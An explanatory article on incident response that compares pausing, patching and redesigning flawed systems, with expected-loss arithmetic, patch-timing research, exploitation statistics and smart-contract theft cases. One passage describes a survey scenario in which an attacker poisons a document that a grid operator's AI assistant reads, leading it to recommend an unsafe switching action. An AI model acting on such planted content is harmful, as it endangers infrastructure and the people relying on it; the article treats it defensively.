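# Incident response for deployed systems with security flaws: pausing, patching and redesign

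## What happens after a flaw is found in a system already in use?

Incident response is the organised work of limiting harm and then repairing the damage when a computer system's security fails or is about to fail. Its methods come from office and government networks, where an organisation owns its machines and can switch them off. Engineers now apply the same methods to programs that hold money on blockchains and to artificial intelligence (AI) models, where some of the usual steps are hard or impossible. In each setting, the people who run a flawed system can pause it, patch it while it runs, or redesign the part that allowed the flaw.

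### The basic terms, by way of a gift card

A small chain of cafés sells gift cards, and the owner promises her accountant that customers will never spend more with the cards than they paid for them. A property that a system should always keep, like this one, is called a guarantee. Each café's till holds its own copy of every card's balance, and the tills compare copies once an hour. A customer with a £20 card can therefore buy £20 of coffee beans in one café, then spend the same £20 in another before the tills next compare copies. The copies can disagree for up to an hour, which is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system break a rule it should enforce. Spending the same £20 twice is an exploit, a term for either a working method of using a vulnerability or its actual use.

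The owner hears of the trick on a Saturday and tells her staff to refuse gift cards until further notice. This is a pause, a temporary stop that she intends to reverse. It is also a form of containment, which is any action that limits the harm without removing the cause. On Monday the supplier of the tills sends a patch, an update that makes each till check with the others before it accepts a card. The patch blocks this flaw but leaves the design, with its many copies, unchanged. The copies may therefore still disagree in other ways, for instance if one till records a refund and the others don't.

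In the spring the chain redesigns the system by moving every balance to a single central ledger and giving the accountant two running totals, money paid in and money spent. Each balance now has only one copy, so records of it can't conflict, and the accountant can check the guarantee without relying on the tills. Remediation is all the work that removes the cause of an incident and its after-effects, so it also includes cancelling the false balances and correcting the books.

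### The incident cycle

Security engineers usually describe incident response as a cycle of six steps: preparation, detection, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a standard version that groups the six steps into four phases. The *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), turned the cycle into instructions for civilian federal agencies.

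CISA tells agencies to prepare before an incident by writing down who will lead the response, recording what normal activity looks like so that departures from it stand out, and testing their containment measures. NIST observed that deciding whether to shut down a system, disconnect it or disable some of its functions is much easier for people who already have a strategy and a procedure. In the cafés, for example, the person on shift on Saturday has to know beforehand whether she may refuse the cards.

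For many organisations, detection is the hardest step. An organisation's intrusion sensors may produce thousands or even millions of alerts a day. NIST warned that even an accurate alert does not prove an attack, because a server can crash for other reasons and people can edit the wrong file by mistake. Someone has to decide whether an incident has happened, what kind it is and how far it reaches.

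Containment gives a team time to work out a proper remedy, but it may interrupt a service that people need or destroy evidence. Some intruders also watch the defenders, so blocking one point of entry too early may warn an attacker who has two others. Waiting for the full picture, however, leaves the attacker inside the system. Disconnecting a machine can also cause more damage. NIST gave the example of a malicious program that regularly contacts another computer and, once the contact fails, overwrites or encrypts everything on the disk.

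In the eradication step, the team removes whatever the attacker left behind and deals with the vulnerability that let the attacker in. CISA cautions that intruders often keep several hidden ways back in, and tells the team to return to analysis if new activity appears, so the team may repeat the middle steps of the cycle. In the recovery step, the team restores the system, confirms that it works normally, and watches it closely. A federal agency must also submit a completed checklist and a report, and CISA may demand further work before it closes the case. This provides a modest outside check on the claimed repair, though CISA examines paperwork and logs more than the system itself.

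NIST called learning and improving one of the most important parts of incident response and the part that teams most often omit. It recommended holding a meeting within several days of the end of an incident to discuss what happened and when, what the staff would do differently, and what would prevent a repeat.

### What NIST changed in 2025

In April 2025, NIST replaced its 2012 guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Nelson and colleagues argue that the old cycle suited a period when incidents were relatively rare, narrow in scope and over within a day or two. They write that incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so an organisation cannot wait until the end to review what it has learned. They give no figures to support this account.

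Their revision, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, organizes incident response around the six Functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general catalogue of security outcomes. Three of the Functions continue whether or not there is an incident: Govern (set strategy and policy), Identify (understand the risks) and Protect (use safeguards). The other three, Detect, Respond and Recover, make up the response. Improvement, a category within Identify, collects lessons from every Function at any time and uses them to improve all six. Nelson and colleagues map the old phases to the new scheme as follows.

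| Phase in the 2012 guide | Functions in the 2025 revision |
| --- | --- |
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) |

Containment and eradication remain as two entries under Respond, so the steps have changed less than the model that organises them. The larger loss is the step-by-step guidance, which the revision leaves out because techniques differ so much between organisations and change so often. It points to playbooks instead, such as CISA's. A responder who needs to know what to do during an incident will probably still follow the old sequence. Nelson and colleagues also say that an organisation need not adopt their model and should use whichever one suits it.

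One recommendation is that operators check a restored system for remaining signs of compromise and fix the root causes of the incident before returning it to production. This is in effect a restart condition, something operators must show before a paused system may run again. Each organisation has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### A flaw without an attack

The cycle best fits an attack in progress. Often, though, an engineer or an outside researcher finds a flaw with no sign that an attacker knows of it. NIST distinguished precursors, which are signs that an incident may occur in future, from indicators, which are signs that one may be under way or already over. News of an exploit for an organisation's mail software is a precursor. Most attacks give the target no precursors.

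CISA has separate playbooks for incidents and vulnerabilities. The incident playbook is for confirmed malicious activity that is, or may turn out to be, a major incident. The vulnerability playbook is for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Neither covers a flaw that only its finder knows about. Nelson and colleagues do include a process for receiving and answering reports of flaws from third parties. They also define vulnerabilities to include weak procedures and internal controls, as well as weaknesses that someone could trigger by accident.

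A well-meaning person who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the system's maintainers and keeps the details secret until a fix is ready. The maintainers have to work quickly, even though there may be no attacker, because someone else may find the flaw independently, someone who knows about it may leak it, or an attacker may have been using it unnoticed for months. Adding engineers speeds up the repair but also makes a leak more likely. Releasing the fix creates another risk, because anyone who can compare the old code with the new can see what changed and may work out why. Users then need to install the patch before attackers use it to develop an exploit.

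During an attack, the harm is already growing, and a team may have to stop the system before it understands the flaw. When a flaw is reported privately, the team can prepare the patch first and choose when to release it. A public pause at that stage may even do harm, since customers who read that gift cards are suspended "because of a balance error" would know where to look for the flaw. But silence leaves users exposed to a risk they have not agreed to take, and the absence of known attacks is weak evidence that there have been none.

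### Pause, patch, redesign

Pausing, patching and redesign often follow one another. In its earlier guidance, NIST graded containment measures by how long they should last, from an emergency workaround to be removed in four hours, to a temporary one to be removed in two weeks, to a permanent solution. The 2025 revision keeps this approach. For large incidents, the earlier guidance also advised recovering in phases, with quick changes over days or weeks to raise overall security, followed by longer-term work such as changes to infrastructure. The developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash did all three in 2026, when they shut off a flawed part of the network, patched it within days and replaced it within two months.

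The three responses also compete for the same engineers and the same limited patience. Once Monday's update gets the café tills working again, the complaints stop, and the owner may leave the quotation for a central ledger unanswered for years. If she instead refuses gift cards until the ledger is ready in the spring, her customers hold cards that they cannot use for months. If she rushes the ledger, she may replace a flaw she understands with one she does not. A fourth option, which Nelson and colleagues list among the standard responses to risk, is to accept the risk and carry on. This can be reasonable for a small flaw in a system that people depend on.

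All of this assumes that an operator can stop the system, change it, and undo at least some of the damage. Smart contracts and AI models weaken different parts of that assumption.

### Why smart contracts are hard to repair

A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, which all check new entries by the same rules. A smart contract is a program stored on that ledger that holds and moves assets by its own rules. Because all those computers run the program, no single operator can shut it down. The code is public, so attackers can study both it and any repair. The code may be impossible to change unless its developers provided for changes beforehand. Losses are usually final because no bank can reverse a transfer.

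Planning for containment starts at the design stage. *Incident Response Recommendations*, a guide for smart-contract developers, begins with decisions to make before launch: which components should be pausable, which should allow an upgrade or a move to a new contract, and which should have no central control. Each choice has drawbacks. Pausing one contract can disrupt others that rely on it. An upgradeable contract carries its own risks, most obviously that someone who steals the upgrade key can install malicious code. Decentralised components leave fewer ways to intervene and require more coordination among more people. The guide therefore recommends using a multisig rather than a single key, and advises against giving one address several powers. A multisig is an account that acts only when a set number of key holders sign.

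The other difficulty is that some exploits run too fast for a person to react, which is a reason to use software that pauses the contract automatically when it detects something suspicious. But a false alarm would halt a healthy system, and *Incident Response Recommendations* leaves each team to weigh that risk against the risk of reacting too late. To define what counts as suspicious, a team must first identify the contract's invariants, which are guarantees it must always keep, like the café's promise. Attackers also take over the websites and social media accounts around a contract, and teams can still repair those with ordinary methods.

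### Why AI models are hard to repair

Programmers can fix a flaw in ordinary software by finding the faulty instruction and changing it. They can patch the conventional code around a current AI model in the same way, but not the model itself. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, an enormous set of numbers that a training process adjusted using examples, and these contain no faulty instruction that a programmer could find and change.

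According to *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, engineers secured systems such as power and water assuming that components behave within known bounds and that decisions move at human pace. Frontier AI models, by contrast, behave probabilistically, depend on data and suppliers that the operator cannot fully inspect, use tools automatically and act at machine speed. Probabilistic behaviour makes recovery harder to confirm, because a model that answers a question safely once may answer it differently later. Tools increase the harm a bad answer can do, because the model can carry out an action instead of only suggesting it.

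An invented case from the same survey shows how the incident cycle can become hard to carry out. A company that runs an electricity grid uses an AI assistant that reads manuals, fault tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools reuse the same false information, which delays containment. Wiping the assistant's computer would not help, because the false information is in a document the assistant reads from elsewhere. The model may also belong to a vendor, and it may be unclear which company should act.

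Thapa and colleagues favour what they call bounded deployment: narrow permissions, controlled access to tools, isolation from other systems, a way to roll back, and human approval at set points. These measures leave the model's flaws in place but limit what they can affect. There are fewer established procedures for the response itself. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked AI incident-response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective things to work on, but not in the top ten for importance. These rankings are opinions rather than measurements, and several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security products or services.

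An operator's ability to pause or replace a deployed model depends on who holds the weights. A company that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it from every user at once, and the AI companies that paused training runs in 2026 had the same kind of control over their own machines. A company that publishes the weights gives up this control, because anyone can copy the file and run it on computers the company cannot reach. The company can release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep using it.

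## How can one decide between stopping, patching and rebuilding?

An operator who learns of a serious flaw must quickly decide whether to keep the system running while engineers prepare a fix. The decision about whether a patch is enough or the flawed part needs replacing can usually wait a few weeks. In both cases, the operator weighs a known loss against an uncertain one. Simple arithmetic helps, mainly by showing which numbers the answer depends on.

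### Stop now or keep running?

Suppose a payments company holds $200 million for its customers and finds a flaw that would let an attacker take all of it. All figures for this company are illustrative. Whether to stop, patch or rebuild depends on five quantities.

- L is the loss if someone exploits the flaw, here $200m.
- h is the chance of exploitation in any one hour.
- T is the number of hours until a fix is ready, here 48.
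- c is the cost of an outage per hour, here $50,000.
- K is the one-off cost of stopping and restarting, here $1m. On a blockchain it may include the damage to trust when someone stops a ledger that users believed nobody could stop.

If h stays the same from hour to hour, the chance that nobody exploits the flaw for T hours is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. The chance that somebody does is therefore 1 − e^(−hT), which is close to hT when hT is small. Multiplying by L gives the expected loss from carrying on, so stopping pays when

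L(1 − e^(−hT)) > cT + K

The right-hand side is 48 × $50,000 + $1m, or $3.4m. The left-hand side depends on h.

| Hourly chance of exploitation | Chance within 48 hours | Expected loss if the service runs | Cost of stopping | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 4.7% | $9.4m | $3.4m | Stop |
| 0.036% | 1.7% | $3.4m | $3.4m | Equal |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | about $1m | $3.4m | Keep running |

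Few people can intuitively judge hourly probabilities this small. Dividing the cost of stopping by the loss gives 1.7%, and it is easier to judge whether an attack in the next two days is more or less likely than that.

Whether to stop depends on how long the repair takes. For a four-hour fix, the company pays the full $1m restart cost to avoid only a brief exposure, so stopping is worthwhile only if h is above about 0.15%. For a 30-day repair, the threshold falls to about 0.028%. Beyond about 166 days, the outage would cost more than the $200m at stake, so stopping would not be worthwhile however likely an attack was.

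Capping withdrawals may also be cheaper than a full stop. If the company can reliably limit them to $10m a day, an attacker can take at most $20m in two days. The expected loss is then under $1m even at the higher value of h, and most customers can still use the service.

### Patch or rebuild?

Suppose that the patched system still has a 2% chance each year of a similar loss, because the design that allowed the flaw remains, and that a rebuilt system would have a 0.2% chance. On the same $200m, the expected loss is $4m a year with the patch and $0.4m with the rebuild. If the company expects to use the system for another five years, the rebuild saves about $18m. It is worth doing if it adds less than that to the cost of the patch, including engineers' time and moving customers to the new system. For a system due to retire in a year, the saving is only $3.6m.

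This estimate is much less certain than the one for stopping, because nobody can observe the rebuilt system's 0.2% figure in advance and new code contains new mistakes. If the true figure is 1.5%, the saving over five years shrinks to $5m. The company should therefore be willing to pay for good evidence that the new design excludes the old class of flaw.

On the same figures, an operator would patch first even after deciding to rebuild. If the rebuild takes 60 days and the company stays closed throughout, the outage costs $73m. Running the patched system for those 60 days, at a 2% yearly risk, has an expected cost of about $0.7m.

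### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The formula assumes that h is constant, but a public pause or a patch can raise it suddenly by showing attackers where to look. Suppose the flaw is secret and h is 0.01%. Running quietly for two days then has an expected cost of about $1m. When the company publishes its fix, h rises to 0.5% for the 24 hours that partner banks need to install it. Staying open that day has an expected cost of about $23m, while closing costs $2.2m. The company may do best to run quietly while it prepares the fix and stop when it publishes.

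Some harm is also hard to detect, and the loss may grow while it goes unnoticed. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has found intruders who stayed in network equipment for nearly 400 days. Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that organisations that keep logs for the standard 90 days can't then establish how such an intruder got in or how far the intrusion reached.

Other harm is irreversible. An expected-loss calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $200m the same as a certain loss of $2m. A company that could survive losing $2m but not $200m should stop at a lower h than the formula gives, and so should a company whose customers would lose their savings.

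The result also depends on whose costs the company counts. If a closed service costs customers $450,000 an hour on top of the company's own $50,000, a two-day stop costs $25m in total and is no longer worthwhile at an h of 0.1%. But if customers would bear nine-tenths of the losses from a theft, a company that counts only its own share calculates an expected loss of $0.9m, well below $3.4m, and stays open when it should close.

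The biggest difficulty is that operators hardly ever know h. They can start with the share of published flaws that attackers go on to exploit. Most published flaws are listed in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and each entry is known as a CVE. According to VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks attacks, attackers had exploited about 1% of the 2025 CVEs by the end of that year. If the average entry had been public for six months, that is very roughly 0.0002% an hour, or about 1/150 of the payments company's threshold. But this average includes many minor flaws in little-used programs and counts only the attacks that somebody noticed, so h could be much higher for a flaw worth $200m to a thief.

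### Early research on when to patch

Reasoning of this kind goes back at least to Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, who asked when a system administrator should install a patch. An administrator who installs it at once may find that it is defective and breaks the system. One who waits may suffer an attack in the meantime. Beattie and colleagues compared two expected costs:

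- The cost of patching is the chance that the patch is bad, times the cost of recovering from a bad patch, plus the cost of installing it.
- The cost of not patching is the chance of a breach, times the cost of recovering from one.

Over time, a patch becomes less likely to prove faulty, as other people install it and report any trouble, but a breach becomes more likely as attack tools spread. The administrator should install the patch as soon as the expected cost of patching is no higher than that of not patching. If installation costs almost nothing and recovering from a breach costs C times as much as recovering from a bad patch, this means patching once the chance of a bad patch is no more than C times the chance of a breach.

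Beattie and colleagues examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001, 112 of which had a patch to study. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or nearly 18%. Half of the problems were found within about 17 days of the patch's release, though one took 500 days. When the team plotted how long vendors took to resolve these problems, the curve bent at about 10 days and again at about 30, and they suggested patching at one of those two points.

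The sample was small, and the researchers acknowledged that the bends might be due to chance. A more serious weakness is that they could not find usable figures for the chance of a breach, which they said each site must measure for itself. The advice to patch at 10 or 30 days therefore rests only on data about bad patches, not on data about how fast attackers move. They also noted that the delay would work much less well if everyone adopted it, since fewer people would be finding the defects in patches.

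Beattie and colleagues deliberately left out the question of when to switch a service off. They argued that anyone who can manage with the service off "probably should not be running that service at all", or should run it where an intrusion would not matter much. That seems too strong, because the payments company can close for two days but not permanently. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later used methods from economics to time patches in large organisations, weighing the confidentiality of information against its availability.

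### Deciding without knowing h

An organisation with thousands of machines can't estimate h for every flaw on each one. In June 2026, CISA (2026) gave US federal agencies a simpler method in Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for fixing flaws based on four questions. These are whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, whether strangers can reach the machine over a public network, whether an attacker can reliably automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack would give the attacker total or only partial control.

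CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers, which fit into a small table.

| Flaw and machine | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not in catalogue, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
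| Not in catalogue, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In catalogue, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| In catalogue, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

The first three questions give rough evidence about h, and the fourth gives rough evidence about L. None of them concerns the cost of an outage. The deadlines apply to the repair, so an agency must still decide whether to keep the machine running in the meantime. However, Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, an account by lawyers, notes that taking a system off the internet can change its deadline. In the table, an agency that disconnects a machine with an automatable, total-control flaw outside the catalogue has 60 days instead of three, although disconnecting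 a public website is itself an outage.

A "no" to the first question is weak evidence. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and in the first half of 2026 it saw them exploit 61 of the flaws on that period's list of newly exploited flaws. Only 12 of the 61 were in CISA's catalogue (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

### How quickly do attackers exploit new flaws?

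Google's analysts measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that it fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, and Kutscher gives an estimate of −7 days for 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, attackers were using the flaw before a patch was available. At −7 days, an administrator who waited ten days to apply the patch, as Beattie and colleagues suggested, would apply it 17 days after attacks began.

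VulnCheck's figures look quite different. Garrity finds that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Garrity's earlier *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) shows that the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025. That share fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. About 200 flaws became known targets within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025.

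Google and VulnCheck measure different things. Google counts from the patch and VulnCheck from publication, and a third of VulnCheck's recent cases are in website-management software, largely WordPress plugins. A few flaws that attackers used long before any patch can also pull an average below zero while barely moving a median. I would put more weight on the pattern they share, that attackers are already using a sizeable minority of exploited flaws when defenders first hear of them.

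Neither figure gives h, because both leave out the flaws that nobody exploited. Garrity reports that the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 while the number of published flaws rose by 45%, so the typical new flaw has become less likely to be exploited, at least so far. This may not be true of serious flaws. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) counts 146 newly published high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Both companies sell security products, and exploitation is often discovered months late.

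Meanwhile, defenders have become slower to patch. CyberScoop reports that in Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38%. So for many of them, T is much longer than the 48 hours in the example, even when a patch is available.

### What have AI tools changed?

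Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that attackers are using AI to cut the time to exploit a known flaw from months to hours, but gives no measurement to support this. Kutscher, whose firm investigates breaches, does not regard the breaches of 2025 as the direct result of AI, and blames most intrusions on ordinary human and systemic failures. The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because attackers may be using AI to work faster without depending on it.

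Laboratory tests provide firmer evidence, though of what AI tools can do rather than what attackers have done with them. *FORGE* (2026) reviews earlier results. Agents built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, exploited 87% of 15 published flaws when given their descriptions. A later system called CVE-GENIE reproduced 51% of 841 published flaws at $2.77 each. Many of its failures had mundane causes. It could not set up the old software in 110 cases, and it reached its time or cost limit in 198.

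In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a test of its Mythos Preview model on recently patched flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) summarises the result as a fall from weeks to hours in the time needed to exploit a flaw. The model produced a proof of concept, a basic demonstration that an attack works, for 18 of the 21 Microsoft flaws in the test. The first took 31 minutes and all 18 took less than six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*. For eight flaws the model also built a complete attack that gave an ordinary user full control of a Windows machine, at about $2,000 each.

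All eight exploits were ready within 18 hours. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic compared this with Microsoft's own update service, which typically takes seven days to deliver a patch to 90% of enrolled machines and forces a restart only on day 11. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* reports Anthropic's argument that monthly patches and staged releases are based on the assumption that an exploit takes weeks of expert work. Anthropic adds that its publicly available models could also build exploits with their safety filters off, though less successfully.

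Anthropic was testing its own product, and it concedes that turning such an exploit into a real campaign takes more work. The test should still make operators less confident in their estimates of h. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the flaws, according to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*. Those ratings may still prove right if attackers choose not to exploit the flaws, but operators can no longer assume that an exploit is too hard to write.

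Garrity is sceptical of the wider alarm. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI help, he could confirm that 14 had been exploited, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. This is useful evidence about flaws that AI tools discover, but it is little evidence of how fast attackers can use AI to exploit flaws that others have discovered and patched, which is what Anthropic tested.

AI tools can shorten T as well. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes systems in which separate agents locate a fault, write a patch and check it. But the patch still has to reach the machines that need it. Suppose the payments company's partner banks take seven days to install the fix instead of one, with h at 0.5% throughout. The expected loss from staying open that week is about $114m, while closing for the week costs $9.4m.

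## How are smart contracts stopped, who may stop them, and how often does it save the money?

The payments company in the earlier examples could stop its service by switching off its own servers. Developers can't stop a smart contract that way, so if they want to be able to stop it, they have to include a way to do so in its code before launch. Otherwise, only the people who run the blockchain can intervene.

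Most of the contracts discussed here belong to decentralised finance, or DeFi, in which programs lend, exchange and store money without a bank. Each DeFi service, known as a protocol, may consist of many contracts.

### From a pause flag to a frozen chain

The most common way to stop a smart contract is a pause flag, a true-or-false value stored in the contract. A lending protocol with functions for depositing, borrowing, repaying and withdrawing can use it as follows.

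1. Before launch, the developers put a check at the start of each function that reads the flag. While the flag is false, the function runs as usual.
2. When someone finds a flaw, an authorised account calls a separate function that sets the flag to true.
3. From then on, any call to a guarded function fails at the first step. The blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so no money moves.
4. Once the team has a fix, an authorised account sets the flag back to false.

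OpenZeppelin, a company that audits smart contracts and publishes reusable code, supplies this check as a ready-made component. A pause blocks the guarded functions for everyone, including a borrower who urgently wants to repay, but any function the developers forgot to guard keeps working.

A team can reduce this disruption by giving each function or asset its own flag. Dotcom's *Defensive Protocol Design* describes how Compound, a lending protocol, responded when a token it accepted as collateral began to lose its value. Its risk adviser proposed freezing further borrowing of certain other tokens, which kept holders of the failing token from borrowing those tokens against it and never repaying the loans.

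A withdrawal limit can work automatically. The contract tracks how much money has left in the current period and rejects any withdrawal that would push the total over the limit. This gives the team time to notice a theft and pause the contract, but it also makes honest customers wait when they want to leave in a hurry. A limit on each transaction is weaker, because the threshold is public and an attacker can split the theft into smaller transactions. Dotcom therefore suggests adding a monitoring program that runs outside the blockchain, keeps its criteria private and can pause the contract.

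*Temporarily Restricting Solidity Smart Contract Interactions* (2024) proposes another automatic restriction, which stops the same party from using a contract repeatedly within a short time. In 2023, attackers took more than $136m in exploits that spanned only a few transactions or blocks. The restriction could also block legitimate programs, which sometimes combine several calls.

Pausing a contract doesn't repair it, so many protocols use two contracts. The first, the proxy, has a permanent address and holds the money. It forwards each request to the second, which contains the rules. To make a repair, the team pauses the protocol, publishes a corrected second contract, points the proxy to it, and lifts the pause. Customers keep their balances, though an upgrade may introduce new flaws.

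Some protocols delay each change by several days so that users who dislike it can leave first. This delay is harmful in an emergency because it also holds up fixes. When a bug caused Compound to give away too many of its own tokens, the team quickly proposed a fix, but more people exploited the bug before the fix could take effect. Dotcom puts the total drained at $147m, some of which the recipients later returned.

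Validators, the operators whose computers check transactions and add them to the blockchain, can take the broadest measures, and they need no special feature in the flawed contract to do so. If enough of them refuse transactions from a particular account, its money cannot move, and if enough of them stop work, the whole blockchain halts. During a $570m theft in October 2022, BNB Chain's validators halted the chain, which blocked everyone else's transactions too. Zcash's network-wide stop in 2026 also happened at this level. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, cite a survey of 166 blockchains in which 16 had working functions for freezing funds and another 19 could have added them with fairly small changes.

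### Three thefts

The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, had raised $150m when an attacker began to drain it in June 2016. The fund's rules held the stolen money in place for about four weeks, which left time to debate a response. Ethereum's developers and users settled on a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's rules that computers running the old software do not accept. The new rules moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Elem and Talmon score the fork as a complete success, although a minority rejected it and kept the old blockchain running as Ethereum Classic.

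Nine years later, validators of the Sui blockchain acted much faster. On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $223m from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, but was slow to move most of it. According to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui's decentralization to the test*, the validators coordinated with the Sui Foundation and changed a configuration file so that their computers rejected transactions from the thief's wallet. The change, made without a vote, froze about $160m. Mysten Labs, the company that developed Sui, then proposed code that would let a chosen recovery transaction skip the usual signature check. It withdrew the proposal within hours after a backlash.

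Within days, Sui's validators voted on a proposal to take the frozen money from the thief's two accounts through an upgrade, without the thief's signature. The Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* reported that validators with 90.9% of the stake, the coins that carry voting rights, voted for it. The money went to a multisig wallet that needed four of six signatures. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* compares the vote with the DAO fork, which "fractured the Ethereum community". The Sui vote authorized the recovery, but the freeze that made it possible happened before any vote.

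The third theft hit Balancer, an exchange protocol whose power to pause had a time limit. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100m from it across nine blockchains, as Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) recounts. Balancer's code rounded some amounts in the wrong direction, and the attackers made the tiny errors add up. Balancer keeps customers' money in separate pools. It could pause each affected pool only for a fixed period after launch, and that period had expired for pools of the older version, v5.

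According to Rekt's *Balancer*, an automatic system from the monitoring firm Hypernative responded within 20 minutes of the first alert. A minute later, it had frozen every newer v6 pool that Balancer could still pause. ForkLog cites Balancer's statement that the v5 pools bore most of the losses, while the v6 pools were not extensively drained.

The expired pause windows therefore mattered, though nobody knows how much money longer ones would have saved. Observers' count of the losses rose from $98m to $116.6m within minutes as they traced the thefts. A pause 20 minutes after the first alert might still have come too late to save much of the money in the v5 pools.

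Other groups then tried to recover the stolen funds. StakeWise, a protocol, destroyed $20.7m of its own tokens in the attacker's wallet and created replacements under its control. Gnosis Chain used a hard fork to recover $9.4m. Sonic Labs froze suspect accounts on its blockchain within two hours, but the attacker could still authorise transfers through an account that was not frozen, and 78.5% of the money there was lost.

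### Who can act, and on what

Elem and Talmon classify emergency measures by scope (how much they affect) and authority (who can trigger them). Scope has five levels, from a whole network down to a single account. Authority has three levels. A "signer set" is a fixed group of key holders, a "delegated body" is a committee with limited emergency powers, and a "governance process" is a vote or similarly wide agreement. They liken these to oligarchy, representative democracy and direct democracy.

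| What the measure affects | Key holders | Committee | Vote or wide agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | BNB Chain's halt, 2022 | Poly Network's validators, 2021 | DAO fork, 2016 |
| One asset | Tether's freezes of its own token | Gnosis bridge board's stop on outflows, 2025 | Destruction of tokens stolen from Yearn, 2025 |
| One protocol | Pause of Balancer's v6 pools, 2025 | Aave's guardians | MakerDAO's emergency shutdown, since withdrawn |
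| One function | Pause on borrowing at Rari, 2022 | Aave's pause of a single reserve | MakerDAO's vote on its USDC exchange, 2023 |
| Particular accounts | Sonic's freeze, 2025 | StakeWise's recovery, 2025 | Sui's vote, 2025 |

The scheme is useful because it separates two objections that people often confuse, that a measure affected too many bystanders and that too few people decided on it. But the columns are hard to apply consistently. Elem and Talmon attribute the halt that BNB Chain's validators coordinated to key holders, and the freeze by Sui's validators to a delegated body. They also moved two cases out of the column for votes after a reviewer questioned its results.

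When researchers at the exchange Bybit listed VeChain among blockchains with hidden powers to freeze funds, VeChain replied that its validators enforce a list of blocked accounts that its community had approved by vote in 2019. This defence depends only on who gave permission, since the effect on the owner of a blocked account is the same either way.

### How quickly does anyone press the button?

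*SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) studied 181 incidents on Ethereum and BNB Chain between April 2018 and April 2022, which caused losses of at least $3.24bn. Of the 183 victims, 87 had an emergency pause, but only 51 used it within 48 hours of the start of the incident, 25 of them within six hours and only one within the first hour.

Zhou and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the incidents. Harm was lower where victims reacted better, judged by how soon they paused their contracts and whether they disclosed the incident. The researchers found no strong evidence that having a pause function or a prior audit reduced harm. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, since a pause that comes a day late protects only the funds that haven't already been stolen.

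Elem and Talmon report much faster reactions. In the 52 interventions they checked in detail, key holders typically took about 30 minutes to contain the damage, committees 60 to 90 minutes, and votes days to weeks. Some of the improvement is probably real, because many protocols now pay for constant monitoring. But Zhou and colleagues count from the start of the incident, whereas Elem and Talmon count from the first credible alert. The gap between the two can be long. In the $625m theft from the Ronin bridge in 2022, nobody noticed for six days. Elem and Talmon's sample also includes only well-documented cases in which somebody intervened.

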